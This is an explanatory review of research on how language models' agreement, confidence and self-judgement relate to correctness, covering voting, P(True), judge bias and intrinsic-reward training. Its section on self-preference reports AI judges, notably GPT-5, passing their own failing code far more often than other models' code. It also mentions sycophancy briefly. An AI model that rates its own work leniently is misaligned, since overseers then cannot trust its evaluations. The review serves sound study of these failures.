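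Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both can happen because a large vote pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. For example, if single samples are right 10%, 10% and 60% of the time on three questions, and one wrong answer leads on the first two, voting lowers accuracy to about 0% on those two and raises it to about 100% on the third. Average accuracy rises from 27% to 33%. When a model gets most questions wrong, voting will usually lower accuracy on most of them, so the share of questions on which accuracy falls is a poor guide to whether voting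 is worthwhile.

Voting over repeated samples sometimes lowers average accuracy too. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) asked Google's Gemini about things that videos imply but don't show directly. A single call scored 78.5%, and a vote of three runs scored 77.4%. The paper attributes the drop to repeated misreadings, such as counting the same person twice across two shots. The drop is small, but it is consistent with the model repeating the same errors across runs.

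### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Voting can improve accuracy even if the size of the majority is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. Ding (2026) examined this relationship in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course collected, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. They took 50 samples for each question in GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Across models, tests and prompts, the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

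GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA and one of the weakest correlations. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, and its answers were slightly more accurate.

The models in these results were not told to reason before answering. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%. Ding also tested Claude models on 48 questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement.

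Some of the agreement among samples on multiple-choice tests comes from the order of the options. A model that tends to choose a particular letter can give the same answer repeatedly, whatever that option says. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the margins of error overlap. The majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions.

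Lucky guesses also limit how well agreement can work on such tests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates the limit by assuming that a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance of a lucky guess is c, the model's accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. No score computed from the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

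K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Google's Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA answers that could be graded. With four options, this implies that it knew about 18% of the answers and that 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The limit on AUROC is then 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is low but closer to that limit than to a perfect score of 1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options, agreement had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 for two Qwen3 models.

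Agreement is also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Bahuguna took eight samples from Qwen2.5-7B and added more, up to 64, only if fewer than 75% agreed. This used 37% fewer samples than always taking 64 and scored 36.8% instead of 36.9%. Both rules only have to predict when further samples won't change the result, even if that result is wrong.

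### Where the agreement on wrong answers comes from

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether wrong majorities look like the 0.45 example, with each sample drawn independently from a distribution that favours the wrong answer. They looked only at votes that were wrong. For each question, they estimated the model's usual mix of answers from other batches of samples, simulated independent draws from that mix, and calculated

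φ = agreement in simulated wrong votes / agreement in actual wrong votes.

If the winning answer gets 80% of the real votes and 72% of the simulated votes, φ is 90%. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, φ was 81–93% for GPQA and 59–78% for AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models, using one prompt for all of them. In these samples, φ was 100–106% on both tests. They attribute the excess over 100% to estimating each mix of answers from only three other batches.

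Separate calls with the same prompt and settings share no memory, so we should expect a figure close to 100%. The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may come from how the data were collected. Ding's 53 participants wrote their own prompts, and different prompts can favour different wrong answers. A mix estimated from other people's batches would then look more scattered than any single batch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the collection method.

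If samples are independent draws, taking more of them gives a more precise estimate of the model's own probabilities. It can't correct those probabilities, so once it is clear which answer is most probable under the model, further samples add no evidence about whether that answer is true.

### Self-consistent errors

Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest to detect this way. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and every further sample has the same meaning. The researchers drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted two answers as equivalent if each implied the other.

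A model can make a self-consistent error even when it gives the right answer a sizable probability, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 widens the leading answer's advantage. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.82 at a temperature of 1 and the right one has 0.18, all 15 samples drawn at 0.5 will be wrong about half the time. Simhi and colleagues similarly found more errors with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

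Tan and colleagues counted errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes. They may not be the same errors in each model, since a larger model could correct some while becoming more certain of other wrong answers that used to vary.

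The team then tested how well different detectors separate errors from correct answers. They used two sets of questions with equal numbers of errors, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
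| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.925 | 0.792 |

The fall in AUROC for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every such error has an entropy of zero, it ties with the unanimous correct answers and looks safer than the other correct answers. The AUROC then can't exceed 0.5, apart from small differences between batches of samples. We would expect a value of 0.461 if about 92% of the correct answers were unanimous.

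Token probability should also fall, because a model is more likely to repeat an answer to which it gives a high probability. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, since neither method measures agreement. They suggest that these errors resemble correct answers in how the model scores them and in its internal activations, although the probes still detect many of them.

Popular misconceptions may be one reason a model repeats the same false answer across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with five samples per question. Wrong answers had a slightly higher average entropy than correct ones, at 0.115 against 0.060. Entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77–0.92 for probes. Tan and colleagues also suggest that misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training could be responsible,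 but they didn't test either.

### Checking with a second model

Repeated sampling from one model can't expose its self-consistent errors, but a different model may not share them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

That figure includes questions the larger Llama model answered correctly, so it doesn't show how often the two agree when both are wrong. Ding measured this for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on GPQA. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50–71% of the time. Based on how often each model wrongly chose each letter, they would have agreed 27–38% of the time by chance. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions. Bahuguna cites similar evidence for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, where they shared consistent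 errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A second model is still useful, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, as the shared errors on Colombian law also suggest.

Tan and colleagues used a second model to build a cross-model probe. They gave the question and the first model's answer to the second model, called the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. They then combined its score with that of a probe on the original model:

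combined score = (1 − λ) × original model's score + λ × verifier's score.

They chose λ separately for each pair of models, using validation data. With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent science errors rose from 0.792 to 0.866. The method takes little compute because the verifier reads the answer only once and doesn't generate any text.

Much of the benefit may come from using a more knowledgeable model. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the verifier's model family, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best λ was 1, so the combined score depended only on the verifier. A user with access to a much stronger model might do better to ask that model the question.

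### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but it may also make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Separate reasoning and ordinary models usually also differ in training and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Each Qwen3 model answered 1,171 questions, drawn from five tests, eight times in each mode. With four other models included for comparison, the study covers 74,944 responses.

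Althoubi measured the concentration of errors with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples for one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For six wrong samples, of which four give one answer and two give another, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47. It is 1 if all the wrong samples match and 0 if they all differ. The averages were:

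| Test | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Several of these differences could be due to chance on their own, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction. The reasoning mode makes fewer errors, and its remaining errors tend to be on harder questions, which could explain the pattern. But when Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers, the index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

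Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers to the MATH-500 problems from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model will produce fewer different answers even if its errors are just as scattered. Mistakes in the answer keys could also raise the collision index, because a better solver would reach the true answer more often and, where the key is wrong, each of those answers would be counted as the same error.

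Voting should be less effective when errors are more concentrated, but the overall results barely show this. Voting matters most on questions where fewer than half of the samples are right, and reasoning cut the average share of these questions from 36.9% to 13.6% in the Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, a vote of eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four models that reasoned and 3.5 points for the four that didn't. The reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

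On AIME, voting helped the reasoning models more than the others, raising their scores by 9.2 points compared with 4.7. When most of a model's samples were right, the vote was wrong on no more than 0.2% of questions.

Althoubi looked more directly for harm from concentration by examining questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. The right answer still won the vote on 9.8% of these questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

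### Giving confident samples more votes

A program can give more weight to samples that look more reliable, instead of counting every sample equally. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five tests. Six used a single signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response or the output of a probe, and the seventh combined all six. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Althoubi found no significant improvement over plain voting in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

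Weighting the votes rarely changes the result. If five samples give one answer and three give another, the three win only if their average weight is more than 1.67 times that of the five. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the roughly 1,000 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may help slightly. The study doesn't cover methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

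What a confidence signal indicates can also depend on whether the model uses reasoning. In the combined method, the fitted weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and −0.176 with it, so in reasoning mode a more probable answer was a sign of error. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes and much larger in magnitude with reasoning.

Because the method fits all six signals together, a negative weight on log-probability means that a higher log-probability predicts error among responses with similar agreement, length and other signals. It doesn't mean that more probable answers are wrong more often overall. Althoubi fitted each model only once and gives no margins of error for these weights.

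A plausible explanation is that a model's reasoning fixes its final answer before the model writes it. Bahuguna's results fit this account. They compare the log-probability of the option letter chosen in each of Qwen2.5-7B's responses with that of the next most likely letter. Even in responses that disagreed with the most common answer, the median difference was at least 20.4, or odds of over 700 million to one. The model gave nearly all the probability to the letter it was about to write, even though another sample of its reasoning would probably have led to a different one.

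Across different questions, this lead was above 10 for 82.0% of right responses and 76.2% of wrong ones. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong responses to the same question. A weighted vote chooses between answers to a single question, so a signal that only separates easy questions from hard ones can't improve the vote's accuracy.

### Overriding the vote

When a majority vote picks a wrong answer, a better method of choosing among the samples can fix it only if at least one sample is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this is true, using three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, only 43% of cases included a right answer among the responses.

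They then collected eight more responses and replaced the original answer if at least k of them agreed on a different one. They compared three sources: the same model reasoning again, programs the model wrote and a computer ran, and a different model.

Asking the same model again raised accuracy by only 0.7 points at k = 5 and never overturned a vote at k = 7 or 8. We would expect this if the new responses come from the same distribution as the old ones.

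Programs were more useful. At k = 5, they corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. At k = 6, they corrected 2.59 and introduced none. Running a program can reveal a result the model would not have predicted, such as the outcome of an exhaustive search, so it adds evidence beyond what another round of reasoning provides. But a program can still solve the wrong problem, and many attempts produced no usable answer. When Ma and Zhang required all eight programs to agree, they overturned votes on only eight different questions.

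A more accurate helper model corrected the most errors, 9.04 per 100 cases at k = 5. Using Qwen3-30B to check an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced the largest gain, raising the smaller model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a vote over the same eight Qwen responses, without the smaller model, scored 84.0%.

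## Asking a model to judge its own answers

A program can also show a model one of its answers and ask whether that answer is correct. P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True", can be high for an answer the model would almost never produce. In Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" a likelihood of about zero but a P(True) of 0.98.

The two numbers differ because they come after different prompts. After the question alone, the model spreads its probability over every possible answer and wording. After a proposed answer, it mostly divides its probability between "True" and "False", so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" could both have a P(True) of 0.95. But the P(True) values of different answers don't have to be consistent. Gemma also gave "BMW" a P(True) of 0.94, although "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" can't both be right.

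Judging can be useful even when a model can't find the right answer. For a birthday that never appears in the training text, a calibrated judge would give any proposed date a P(True) of about 0.3%, so a program could discard it. Misconceptions are harder to catch this way, because training text that repeats a superstition could raise both the probability of the false answer and its P(True).

### The original P(True) experiments

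*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers started with multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA, where larger models did no worse than smaller ones. But a model can choose well by comparing the options, without assessing whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose this option too rarely.

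They then showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from existing tests, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging the models' own answers was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With 20 examples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

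Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that models may be overconfident about what they write. Smaller models' mistakes are probably also easier to spot.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved its judgements of short answers, but helped less with programs and worked mathematics. Part of this gain may come from agreement among the samples. In the paper's example, a question about the third president of the United States, "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the five samples and every other name once. If a model makes the same error in every sample, the list gives it no reason to doubt that error.

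The team also looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These were badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a probability of 95% for one of two options becomes about 76%. The adjustment doesn't change the order of these two-option scores, so it can improve the calibration of P(True) without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

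In a final set of experiments, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, before proposing an answer. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.687 on Python programming and 0.606 on a story-completion test. Training on those tasks as well raised the AUROC to 0.881 on programming and 0.853 on story completion.

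This target measures how often a model's answers are right, which is not quite the same as what it knows. A model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked at random. The predictions could also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the team compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

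### Confidence in words

Where an interface hides token probabilities, users can still ask a model how confident it is. The model's written "90%" is itself generated text, and it need not match the probability the model gives to the answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such a mismatch. If a prompt states that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model can repeat that figure correctly, yet give "heads" a quite different probability when it generates a toss.

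Models' stated confidence also tends to be too high. Hu and colleagues report that in the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model tested had a stated confidence higher than its accuracy.

A model's judgement of whether it can answer a question may contradict what it does when asked directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered "lignite" when asked directly about a brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it didn't know when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer. On another question, the model answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when the prompt asked whether it knew. Further training made its responses consistent in both cases. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

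Reading P(True) from the token probabilities avoids some of these problems. But Tan and colleagues found that it is worse at detecting errors that a model repeats on every sample, which are the errors where a second opinion would be most useful.

### Whether judges favour likely text

If a model rates an answer highly because the text is likely, its rating adds little information beyond the likelihood. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models do this, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two models. They measured likelihood by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A mean of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and a mean of 0.25 gives 4.

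Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexity for six open models. Four of these favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written the responses themselves. The researchers conclude that models appear to prefer their own writing because they prefer familiar text, and a model's own responses usually have low perplexity for it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same tendency.

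GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study, but its perplexities were unavailable. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. However, people preferred GPT-4's response in about 88% of these comparisons, so in some of the cases where it disagreed, they may have chosen the worse response. The paper's examples also mostly differ in style, such as whether a response begins with a disclaimer, so they are weak evidence of how a model judges facts.

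*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers to exam questions, with one right answer in each pair. For the judge model M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between a pair's difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. Not all of this is bias, because a model that has learned a fact should assign the right answer a higher probability. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same, even though it was prompted to ignore language. For low-resource languages such as Yoruba, language explained the most additional variation in the judge's preferences.

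A preference for familiar text could also extend to text from other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, with no model judging its own responses. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make a judge from the strongest family look biased even if it were fair. In these data, that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's responses. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same family, and found that responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in their own family than from other judges.

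Likelihood accounted for much of this difference. The geometric mean token probability was about 0.50 when judge and response came from the same family and 0.25 when they didn't. After controls for quality, style and length, coming from the same family raised the odds of a favourable verdict by about 35%. Adding likelihood to the statistical model reduced this to about 12%, which was still significant. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't show likelihood causes the preference, since good responses could be both more likely and more highly rated. They also measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each response.

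The order of the responses was a larger problem. When the researchers swapped it, the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the family preference.

### Passing one's own mistakes

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure how often a judge accepts an error. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs satisfied individual tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. The correct verdict was already available for each test. Among tests that a program had actually failed, these are the shares that five of the judges marked as passed:

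| Judge | Own programs | Unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, getting 97% of its verdicts right, but it missed more than a third of its own failures. Strong models may make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and a model of similar ability had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly accept its own program as the other model's.

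The researchers call this self-preference, but a model could accept its own errors without favouring itself. If it misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it checks the program, even if it cannot recognise the program as its own. But recognition does seem to matter. Among the nine open models, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs.

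Familiarity with the text doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference either. For the same nine models, the researchers compared outputs within the quarter that had the lowest perplexity for each judge. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio in this group should have been close to 1. It was 1.48 for LiveCodeBench, 1.03 for a set of medical conversations and 0.94 for a test of following instructions. The coding result is evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, but the group is broad, and a judge's own programs could still have had lower perplexity than the others in it. The three higher quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

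More reasoning did not remove the bias on the instruction-following test. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, with wide margins of error. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with any of the three higher settings, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

Using several judges helped more. When five models from different families voted on GPT-5's programs, the LiveCodeBench ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2. It stayed above 1, perhaps because the judges shared some errors. On tests that every program had failed, the judges' mistaken verdicts agreed more often than expected by chance.

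### Asking related questions

Instead of asking a model about its answer, a tester can ask about facts connected to it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 2,000 factual questions from existing question sets and added an average of about eight related questions for each. They then calculated a score,

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers three related ones correctly 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, S is about 0.74. The researchers expected facts with high scores to withstand misleading context better.

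Misleading context reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 33.8% on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples without that context. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer after other agents in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis. Perfect agreement among samples from one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model will give the same answer when the prompt changes.

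The main experiments compared the facts with the highest and lowest 35% of scores, again using only questions that each model had answered correctly every time. In one test, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true but irrelevant facts about it. In the other, similar material came from sources such as blogs or academic papers. Accuracy fell less than in the first experiment:

| Model | Other agents: low score | Other agents: high score | Sources: low score | Sources: high score |
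|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

The models did better on the high-scoring facts in every comparison, by about 8 to 12 points. The reasoning model showed nearly the same gap as the others, but it declined to answer more often on low-scoring facts, and the accuracy figures exclude those responses. The score probably reflects in part how much a model has learned about a subject, so the results don't show that the links between facts make an answer more stable.

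Asking a model to reconsider its answer after the misleading context usually raised accuracy. For Qwen3-30B's low-scoring facts in the test with other agents, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 83.5%. But the test used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so returning to its original answer was always an improvement. The test therefore can't measure how often reconsidering would lead a model back to its own error.

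Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts that it had mostly got wrong, and taught it to keep giving the same answers when the prompt included related or irrelevant text. When the prompt included misleading text, its accuracy on these facts averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The procedure copies the answers of an earlier version of the model, so it could make a false answer just as stable. The researchers acknowledge that someone could misuse it to reinforce incorrect information.

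Their score also requires the correct answers, so it can't directly detect a false answer. A practical version would check the answers for contradictions. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that the national parliament meets in Canberra. The second answer is a reason to doubt the first, even for a tester who doesn't know the capital. This check would work less well for misconceptions that the training text supports with other false claims.

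### Miscalibration as a common diagnosis

Hallucination, sycophancy and poor judgement of one's own ability are usually separate research topics, but Hu and colleagues argue that all of them involve a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. They distinguish four kinds of miscalibration:

- **Probabilistic:** samples don't follow a distribution that the prompt specifies, as when a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 says "7" more than 60% of the time.
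- **Semantic:** confidence in a claim doesn't match how often such claims are right. This includes hallucination and, as an extreme case, sycophancy.
- **Distributional:** outputs cover too few of the valid responses, as in stories that rely on the same stereotypes.
- **Metacognitive:** a model misjudges its own ability, for example by answering from memory when it should look something up.

They present this as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that miscalibration causes them all. It mainly helps by making a tester specify what a probability should match. For example, if a base model repeats a superstition as often as people write it, its probabilities match its training text but are a poor guide to whether the superstition is true.

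### Which checks add evidence

A model's judgment of its own answers adds evidence if it separates right answers from wrong ones with the same likelihood. Suppose 70% of the answers with a certain likelihood are right. If the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has about a 90% chance of being right. If its verdict depends only on likelihood, it treats all these answers alike, and the chance stays at 70%.

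The LiveCodeBench results show how much a verdict's value can depend on which model wrote the answer. By Bayes' rule, a "passed" verdict multiplies the odds that a program really passed by the judge's pass rate for correct programs divided by its pass rate for failing ones. Because the first rate can't exceed 100%, GPT-5's verdict can multiply the odds by at most about 53 for an unrelated model's program, but by at most 2.6 for its own.

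P(True) can provide information that likelihood doesn't, because it doesn't split probability among different wordings of an answer. It also ranked answers better than likelihood did in Gekhman and colleagues' tests. A model's verdict adds little if it follows perplexity, and a stated percentage can differ from the likelihood without being more accurate. The model answers related questions with the same weights but draws on other facts, so these questions can expose an error if it has learned those facts correctly. A judge from another model family helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. Running a program against its tests gives a result that doesn't depend on any model's probabilities, although the tests can miss a bug.

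## Training a model on its own preferences

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they know. The model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. Reference answers are expensive, and they may not exist for questions at the edge of expert knowledge. An intrinsic reward doesn't need them, because it scores solutions by how much they agree with each other or how confident the model is. The most common version uses majority voting, normally a way to choose an answer, as a training signal. A solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the most frequent one among the samples, and 0 otherwise. Other versions reward high token probabilities or low entropy, which means that the model concentrates probability on a few possible next tokens.

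### Why intrinsic rewards sharpen preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to one question. Let p be the total probability of solutions that reach the majority answer. In the notation used earlier for human feedback, where a larger β allows a larger change, one ideal round of training gives

p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p).

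Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^β. In the earlier voting example, one wrong answer has a probability of 45%, the right answer has 35%, and 20 others share the remaining 20%. With β = 1, the leading wrong answer rises to 69% after one round and 98% after four, while the right answer falls to about 1%. The leading answer would have risen just as fast if it had been right.

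He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority never changes and every update strengthens it. Their calculation also starts each round from the current model. If the limit on change were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer's probability would settle at 69% in this example.

Rewards for confidence have a similar effect. If we treat each answer as a single token and reward it with its own log-probability, ideal training changes p to p × exp(β log p), or p^(1+β), before rescaling. With β = 3, it raises every probability to the fourth power. The wrong answer's 0.45 becomes 0.041 and the right answer's 0.35 becomes 0.015, so the ratio between them grows from 1.3 to 2.7. A second round with the same β gives the sixteenth power. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

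| Power | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | about 0% |
| 16 | 98% | 2% | about 0% |

At first, sharpening takes probability mainly from the scattered errors, so the right answer, as the runner-up, gains a little. Accuracy can therefore rise early in training even on a question where the reward favours a false answer.

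### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward worked as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. They tried five intrinsic rewards and varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. The model eventually got worse in nearly every setting, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination.

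The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the raw likelihood of a solution made answers too short. Rewarding low entropy averaged over tokens favours predictable text, so models learned to repeat themselves. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, degraded more slowly.

The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, to see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. On the two problems it corrected, the sample with the highest reward was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong at first.

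How long a model can go through majority-vote training before it collapses depends on what it learned beforehand. In seven models, collapse took between 14 and 195 steps, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. He et al. suggest using this "model collapse step" to choose models for further training. They describe it as needing no true answers, but measuring it by their definition does require them, because they define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards agree with those that true answers would give.

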